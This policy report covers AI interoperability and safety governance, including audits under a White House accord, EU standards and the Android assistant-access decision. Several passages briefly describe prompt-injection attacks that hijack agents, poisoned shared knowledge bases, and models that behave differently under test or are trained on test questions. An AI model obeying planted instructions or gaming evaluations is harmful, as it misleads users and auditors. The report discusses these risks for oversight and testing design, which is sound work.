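| Community-led protocols | NIST looks for barriers to interoperability, and the National Science Foundation helps pay for the security of open-source projects |
| Research on security and identity | NIST studies how agents can prove who they are and develops security tests |

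The programme began by asking for comments on agent security and identity, and NIST has since published guidance on access tokens and agent identity. NIST does not regulate companies, so they can ignore the guidance unless a law, a contract or a government purchasing rule requires them to follow it.

The security tests could be the most useful part because NIST intends them to inform the design of protocols and help consumers compare products, which conformance suites do not do. However, the announcement lists "cementing U.S. dominance" as an aim. Other governments may be slower to adopt standards with that purpose, even if the engineering is good.

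### Auditors under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now owned by SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord calls for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It gave no dates, but in December the companies agreed on some, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

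| Layer | Its job | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems | Plan and timeline by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing an audit |
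| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the others and make sure someone fixes the problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The commitments are voluntary. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The six companies may hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are in place. Those standards are also internal, so six auditors could apply six different sets of criteria. Even if all six companies passed, the public would not know whose controls were strongest.

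Common criteria would have to express the claim that "the controls work" in terms an auditor can measure. Yoo (2026) proposes five components for an AI standard in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*. They might apply to the commitment that models should not break into other systems as follows.

| Component | Possible criterion |
|---|---|
| Performance | Fewer than one unauthorised access in 10,000 agent tasks |
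| Data | A description of the test tasks, and whether the developer trained the model on similar ones |
| Validation | The number of tasks, the exact model and tools, and the rule for deciding what counts as unauthorised |
| Attacks | The same test with hidden instructions that tell the agent to break in |
| Acceptable risk | A comparison with people who do the same work |

An audit's result depends heavily on the number of tasks. Suppose one auditor runs 300 tasks and finds no unauthorised access, while another runs 30,000 at a different company and finds two cases. The first company has the cleaner report, but at 95% confidence its true rate could be as high as 1%, compared with about 0.02% for the second. Without a required sample size, a company could get a better-looking report by paying for a smaller audit.

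Yoo would rather compare agents with the real alternatives than demand zero risk. That is reasonable for a single task, but agents can do far more tasks than people. If one task in 10,000 led to an unauthorised access, a contractor who does 100 tasks a year would cause one about every hundred years, while a fleet of agents that does a million tasks a year would cause 100 a year. The criteria therefore need to limit the total number of unauthorised accesses as well as the rate.

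Models also change after an audit. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, drew lessons from standards in other industries and recommended that US agencies set up procedures for retesting AI systems as they change. It also recommended studying how to accredit certifiers so that they judge companies consistently. Audit rules could require a retest when the developer changes the weights, gives the model new tools or removes a filter. Accreditation would matter because each company chooses and pays its own auditor, who may want to keep the client.

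Outsiders can judge an audit only if they can read its criteria. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, arguing that Congress needs it to write legislation. The same reasoning applies to the Accord. Companies can keep the details of a security weakness private and still publish the criteria, the number of tests and the results.

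### Lessons from older technologies

The CEIMIA report *Aiming for AI Interoperability* studies four earlier attempts at interoperability. Faveri and colleagues draw four lessons: build rules that can adapt, agree early on definitions and measurements, verify instead of relying on trust, and have engineers and regulators work together. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, paid for the study, and Google has an interest in the subject because it created A2A.

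The best-known case Faveri and colleagues discuss is the contest between TCP/IP, the protocols that carry data across the internet, and OSI, a rival design from ISO. Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn published TCP in 1974. ISO began work on OSI in 1978 and published its reference model in 1984, a year after the US military's network had switched to TCP/IP. Faveri and colleagues credit TCP/IP's success to engineers who improved it through use, while OSI's formal process gave participants many opportunities for delay.

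MCP and NLIP fit this pattern, since the protocol with more working software has more users. But TCP/IP's success is only limited evidence for informal methods, because the US government adopted the protocols in its own networks and favoured them in its purchases. Faveri and colleagues write that this helped them win, "merits aside". The comparison with AI is also limited, because the internet can deliver a packet without interpreting its contents, whereas an agent acts on what it reads. Delivering messages correctly therefore solves less of the safety problem for agents.

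In 1865, twenty countries agreed on common rules for the telegraph, and messages crossed Europe faster and more cheaply. When trust broke down, Britain cut Germany's undersea cables in 1914, and in 1917 it intercepted a secret German telegram sent over cables Britain controlled. The interception helped bring the United States into the war. A company that depends on a foreign model provider faces similar risks. It should assume that access could end or that someone could read its messages, and it should have a tested backup.

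INSPIRE, an EU law from 2007, required member states to share environmental data in common formats. Before it, technical differences had made nearly 30% of the datasets useless for work across borders. By 2023 more than 95% were accessible, though their quality was uneven. The law's detailed specifications suited fixed datasets, but the Netherlands had to build costly extra software to connect live air-quality sensors. AI changes faster than environmental mapping, so a law that named particular benchmarks or file formats would probably become outdated even sooner.

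The closest parallel to AI safety testing is the EU's definition of a nanomaterial. In 2011 the European Commission defined it as a material in which at least half the particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres. Laboratories measured the particles with different techniques, so they could classify the same material differently. From 2013 to 2018, the NanoDefine project examined more than 40 techniques, tested procedures across laboratories and built a software tool to help users apply them. The tool could also accommodate the definition's 2022 revision.

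A rule that a model must refuse 95% of harmful requests would likewise mean little without a scoring method, since two methods can give very different rates for the same answers. Evaluators could follow NanoDefine's example by having many laboratories score the same set of answers and comparing the results. Models are harder to measure than particles, though, because a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, and its developer can train it on the test questions.

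### Whether to standardise early

Formal standards often arrive after developers have adopted an alternative. Ecma adopted NLIP more than a year after MCP appeared, and by then many developers had built products on MCP. Large companies can also shape the rules in their own favor. Under the Accord, the six signatories will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety, which their own auditors may then apply. If those practices later became law, a small developer might struggle to pay for an external auditor and an independent board committee. CSET suggests a government office to help smaller businesses comply, which would reduce their costs but not give them a say in the rules.

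*Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) argues that incompatible systems become much harder to reconcile once people depend on them, and that the time for early agreement on AI may be running out. It cites the 1865 telegraph convention as a success for early action. But companies had already run commercial telegraph lines for more than twenty years, so the delegates had plenty of experience to draw on.

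Developers had to rewrite software when MCP removed its opening handshake, which shows the risk of settling a design too soon. Waiting also has a risk, because a later standard can't recover details that were never recorded. For example, most of the test results that Batzner and colleagues collected do not identify the platform that ran the model.

It makes sense to agree now on what evaluators record and what their terms mean, and to keep protocols and pass marks easier to change. Recording the inference engine, numerical precision and chat template with every safety result takes little work and favours no supplier. A fixed pass mark would need revision whenever attackers found a new method, and the largest developers could send the most people to negotiate it.

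## Interoperable rules between countries, and laws that require systems to interoperate

A company that sells one AI model in several countries can usually reuse the records of a safety test, but often not the test's conclusion, because the countries' rules cover different risks and products. Some laws also require a company to open its system to competitors. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give other companies' AI assistants the same access to Android phones that its own assistant, Gemini, has. Google has asked a court to annul the order.

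### Using one safety assessment in several countries

Suppose the developer of the shop's model sells it in the EU, the US and Singapore. Governments can spare the developer some repeated work in the following ways.

| Method | What the governments do | What the developer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | Publish a table that matches the requirements of two frameworks | Show each authority that it meets that authority's own rules |
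| Shared standard | Refer to the same technical text in their rules | Meet any national requirements that the text does not cover |
| Mutual recognition | Keep their own rules but accept each other's test reports or certificates | Usually only file the foreign report |

In 2023, the US and Singapore published a crosswalk between NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. The crosswalk helps developers find documents they can reuse, but it has no legal force.

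Members of CEN and CENELEC, Europe's main standards bodies, must adopt each European standard unchanged as a national standard. Britain's standards institute is still a member, so a European AI standard also becomes a British one. But the legal benefits that the EU's AI Act gives for following the standard apply only in the EU.

Mutual recognition, where countries accept each other's assessments, saves the most work but requires the most trust. Singapore and Finland have accepted each other's security labels for smart home devices since 2021. Under the AI Act, the EU can similarly authorise foreign assessment bodies if it has an agreement with their country.

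Matches in a crosswalk are often partial. For example, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that developers of the most capable models must assign under the code. These can be compared with the layers of control in the White House Accord.

| Responsibility in the EU code | Nearest layer in the Accord |
|---|---|
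| Risk oversight | Independent board committee |
| Risk ownership | No clear equivalent |
| Risk support and monitoring | Internal controls |
| Risk assurance | Internal team and external auditor |

A company that follows the code could reuse much of its paperwork for the Accord. It might still have to hire an external auditor, because the code calls for outside assurance only where appropriate.

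Overlap also depends on which framework is the starting point. Suppose one framework has ten requirements, another has six, and they share five. Evidence for the first covers 83% of the second, but evidence for the second covers only 50% of the first.

### One adversarial test under three frameworks

In adversarial testing, testers try to make a model misbehave, for example with jailbreaks or hidden instructions. Suppose a developer makes 2,000 attempts to get its model to help break into a computer network, and 40 succeed (2%). The developer then improves the safeguards and repeats the test, and 6 succeed (0.3%).

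The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. The Act's code of practice names four risks that developers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must normally involve independent outside evaluators and send a report to the EU's AI Office.

NIST's framework is voluntary and covers all kinds of AI systems. It calls for organisations to evaluate and document how secure and resilient their systems are in the settings where people use them. A companion document on generative AI suggests adversarial testing as one way to do this.

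ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. A certifier checks whether the organisation has defined how it tests its systems and whether it follows its own procedure. The standard doesn't require the tests to include any particular attack.

| Evidence | EU code | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of the 2,000 attempts | Useful, because cyberattacks are one of the four risks | Useful | Useful as an example of the procedure at work |
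| Records of attacks on the shop's refund agent | Mostly outside its scope | Useful to the shop | Useful if the shop wants a certificate |
| Report from outside testers | Normally required | Suggested, though staff who did not build the system may do the work | Not required |
| Decision that 0.3% is acceptable | Must fit risk limits that the developer set beforehand | Left to the organisation | Left to the organisation's own criteria |
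| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Does not replace a test | Helps to show good management | – |

The records of the attempts are useful under all three frameworks, provided they identify the exact model, settings and filters. The conclusion that the model is safe enough is harder to reuse because none of the frameworks sets a maximum success rate, so two authorities could disagree about whether 0.3% is acceptable.

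A developer that starts with the EU's requirements will have most, but not all, of the test evidence it needs for the other two frameworks. For example, a test of whether the model helps hackers doesn't show whether the shop's agent can be tricked into giving a refund.

A certificate for good procedures is especially weak evidence about a product. The French company PIP made breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while a German certifier approved its quality system. Under EU rules, that approval let PIP sell the implants throughout the EU until French authorities stopped their sale in 2010. An AI company could have excellent written testing procedures and still release a model that is easy to attack.

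### Europe's unfinished harmonised standards

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested to support an EU law. Before the standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the law, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act. Once the standard is listed, a company that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it does not.

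These standards are for high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess credit. The shop's agent is probably not one of them. It mainly has to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI, a duty that took effect on 2 August 2026, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

The standards are well behind schedule. Slides from the Council of the EU show that the Commission moved the original deadline of April 2025 to August 2026. The table shows the progress of three of the standards.

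| Standard | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted in July 2026, listed in the Official Journal in October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026, publication planned for January 2027 |

EN 18286 is the first standard to support the AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It covers how a company organises its work, so following it does not show that a particular system is safe. The cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, is more relevant to adversarial testing, because the Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts to manipulate them. CEN-CENELEC's entry for that standard shows that its comment stage began more than eight months late, so the January date may be optimistic.

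The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and its preamble says that late standards had made compliance harder than expected. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to most stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. The postponement spares companies from guessing what the standards will require, but people who apply for jobs or loans have to wait longer for the protection these duties provide.

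Private organisations write these standards, although the EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make sure that these organisations work more openly (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters because a company that helps to write a standard can favour tests that its own products already pass.

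### China, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom

Agreement is harder between countries that do not share a legal system. In *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance*, Chin, Raho and colleagues (2026) compared four such countries for the United Nations University, looking at self-driving vehicles, education and the movement of data across borders. They divided each country's approach into seven components: objectives, regulators, ethical principles, binding measures, frameworks for particular sectors or risks, technical standards, and key risks.

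The countries agree most on aims. All four have signed up to the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, which calls for AI rules that work together across borders. Chin and colleagues also see a general shift from broad principles towards evidence of results, and closer alignment with international standards.

The countries differ more in their binding measures. In October 2025, when the study was written, China had compulsory rules for public generative AI services, and South Korea had passed a general AI law that took effect in January 2026. Singapore and the UK had no general AI law and relied on voluntary guidance and existing regulators.

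Chin and colleagues describe several barriers:

- No global body coordinates the rules, and political tensions make coordination harder.
- Countries use words such as "privacy" and "security" with different meanings.
- Incompatible technology makes it difficult to share data across borders.
- Poorer countries have had little say in what interoperability should mean.

Limits on sharing data between countries could also affect safety tests. A regulator that doubts a foreign test report may want to read the test conversations it is based on. If these contain customers' names and addresses, privacy law may stop the tester from sending them abroad. Testers can avoid this by using invented customer details.

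The study recommends that countries keep their own laws but coordinate them, as a "third way" between separate national rules and identical ones. It also proposes a global benchmark for AI safety and more consistent rules on who is liable when a self-driving car crashes. The benchmark seems easier to achieve, since institutes from Singapore, South Korea and the UK already test AI systems together. But it would not be global without China, which does not belong to their network.

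The Chinese AI company SenseTime paid for the study, and a Chinese government research institute wrote the part on China. These ties could bias the study's assessment of China's rules, though its list of barriers is hard to dispute.

### What Google has to open on Android

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 EU competition law, applies to "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other companies depend on to reach customers. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give competitors free access to the same operating system features that its own services use.

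About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android phone. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains that many of the features an AI assistant needs are available almost exclusively to Gemini. The Commission opened proceedings on 27 January 2026, published draft measures in April, and on 16 July adopted its final decision, which covers 11 features.

| Feature | What another company's assistant will be able to do | Can Google require certification? |
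|---|---|---|
| Home button | Start when the user holds the button, and use what is on the screen | No |
| Wake word | Start when the user says a word, even with the display off | No |
| Central access to app data | Search data that apps keep on the phone | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Suggest actions based on the screen or location | Yes |
| Ambient data | Use live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
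| Structured integration | Use functions that an app offers, such as "send a message" | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate an app in a separate window, as a person would | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Google's on-device models | Use models already on the phone, as fast as Google's services can | No |
| Its own on-device models | Install and run its own models | No |
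| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Google must make most of these changes in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. If Google later improves one of the 11 features for its own services, it must give competitors the improvement at the same time.

### Security conditions and Google's appeal

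Users decide which assistants to install and can refuse them access to any feature. For the five features marked "Yes", Google may also set privacy and security standards, as long as they are objective and treat all companies alike. Google and independent organisations will certify assistants. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and accept applications from 1 May. Each assessment may take no more than four weeks.

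The list of five surprisingly omits live input from the microphone and camera. An assistant needs a certificate to change the screen brightness but not to use this input, although using it could do far more harm. For ambient data, the decision relies on the same consent rules that apply to Google. The Commission's description also does not mention reassessing a certified assistant when a company replaces its underlying model, although the new model could completely change the assistant's behaviour.

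Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* argues that assistants can already use Android's capabilities safely because phone makers help to vet them, and that the decision gives outside apps powerful permissions without this safeguard. Certification addresses part of this objection, but only for the five features. Google's warning of "irreversible harm" is about a separate decision, made the same day, that requires the company to share search data with competitors.

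Apple (2026) objected to the April draft in more detail. It argued that users cannot make sensible decisions about many overlapping permissions, and that an attacker could use hidden instructions to take control of an assistant with access to other apps. It proposed that assistants send requests to a trusted agent within the operating system, which would check each one before acting. This could stop some attacks, but it would also give the gatekeeper's own software control over what competing assistants may do. Apple has an interest in the outcome because the DMA also applies to its iPhone system.

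The decision is binding, though the proceedings could not lead to a fine, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). If Google ignored the decision, the Commission could open a separate investigation and fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that Google and its parent, Alphabet, asked the EU's General Court on 28 September to annul the decision in full or in part. An annulment request suspends a decision only if the court orders it, so Google has to keep preparing for the deadlines.

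### The "Interoperable Context" letter

Companies can also open their systems voluntarily. In December 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and the software company Notion published an open letter, Interoperable Context (2026), about the information that makes an agent useful to a particular customer. They want customers to be able to take this information with them when they switch agents.

| Customers should be able to move or share | May stay private |
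|---|---|
| Documents and other work that agents produce | Conversation histories |
| Knowledge bases | Memories and personalisation |
| Instructions, skills and plugins | Information about the provider's models and systems |

The companies promise to support existing standards such as MCP and AGENTS.md, and to develop new ones where none exist. The letter includes no deadline and no way to check whether a company has kept its promise.

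If the shop changed its agent, it could move its returns policy and its instructions for handling damaged goods. It might lose what the old agent had learned from thousands of conversations, such as which kettles often arrive broken. The companies have a fair reason to keep some of these memories private, since they can contain personal data about the shop's customers. But a shop that cannot move them has less reason to leave. Regardless of what the letter omits, EU data protection law gives individuals a right to a copy of much of the data they have provided.

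The letter omits safety testing, which matters because moving instructions to a new agent does not ensure that the agent follows them. Also, if several agents share one knowledge base, one planted document can mislead all of them. A future standard could at least record who wrote each item and when it last changed, and companies could supply test cases along with the instructions.

### Whether the law should require open systems

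Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, argues for the duty on Android on the grounds that most people carry only one phone. A competing assistant is of little use if it cannot see the screen or act in apps on that phone. Its developer would then have fewer users and less data to improve it, and the market could tip towards Google. Scott Morton notes that US and European authorities spent more than a decade trying to curb Google's dominance in search, largely without success. She acknowledges that AI has more strong competitors today than search had, so a Google monopoly is a risk rather than a certainty.

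The duty could also make it easier to replace an unsafe assistant. If an update made Gemini send messages without users' approval, users could turn it off today, but no other assistant could do all the same work on the phone. From 2027, they could switch to another assistant they had already installed. This would help only if the replacement did not have the same fault. Several assistants may run on the same model, and under a partnership announced in January 2026, Apple will base its own models on Gemini.

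The main drawback is that more companies gain access to sensitive functions. If each assistant had an independent 2% chance (an invented figure) of a serious data leak in a year, someone who gave full access to three would face a 5.9% risk. Users can limit this risk by giving each assistant only the access it needs. Reserving the functions for Google would not make them safe either. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest of 13 models to control with hidden instructions. That model is now old and the test did not involve phones, but the result shows that a platform's owner does not necessarily have the most secure model.

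Screen automation also makes it harder to establish who is responsible for a mistake. Suppose a customer asks an assistant to order two pizzas through a restaurant's app and it orders twenty. The app may record only what look like the customer's own taps, so the assistant's developer, the app's maker, Google and the certifier could all blame one another. Structured integration leaves a clearer record because the assistant calls a named function. Android could solve much of the problem by labelling every automated action with the assistant's name.

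Open access could also lower protection to whatever the common rules require. A phone maker that wanted stricter checks than Google's might not be allowed to impose them, because its changes must not impede interoperability. Mutual recognition between countries carries a similar risk, since developers could take their models to the most lenient assessor. In response, governments can agree on minimum requirements and reserve the right to suspend recognition. They can also accept foreign test records without accepting the verdict, and decide for themselves whether a 0.3% success rate is low enough.

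Dirk Auer of the International Center for Law & Economics also warns, in *EU's Android AI Mandate Could Leave Europeans With Less Choice* (2026), that the duty could leave Europeans with fewer assistants to choose from. For example, a gatekeeper could withhold new features from Europe to avoid sharing them, as Apple did for a time in 2024. Scott Morton doubts that Apple would stay away from a market of 500 million people for long.

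The case for a duty to interoperate is strongest for functions that do little harm when something goes wrong, such as starting an assistant from the home button. An assistant should have to pass a test before it can read private data or act in other apps. The certification terms that Google has to draft by February could require that this test include attacks with hidden instructions and be repeated whenever the model changes. Gemini should have to pass the same test, because it faces the same attacks and Google would then have less reason to make the test needlessly difficult.
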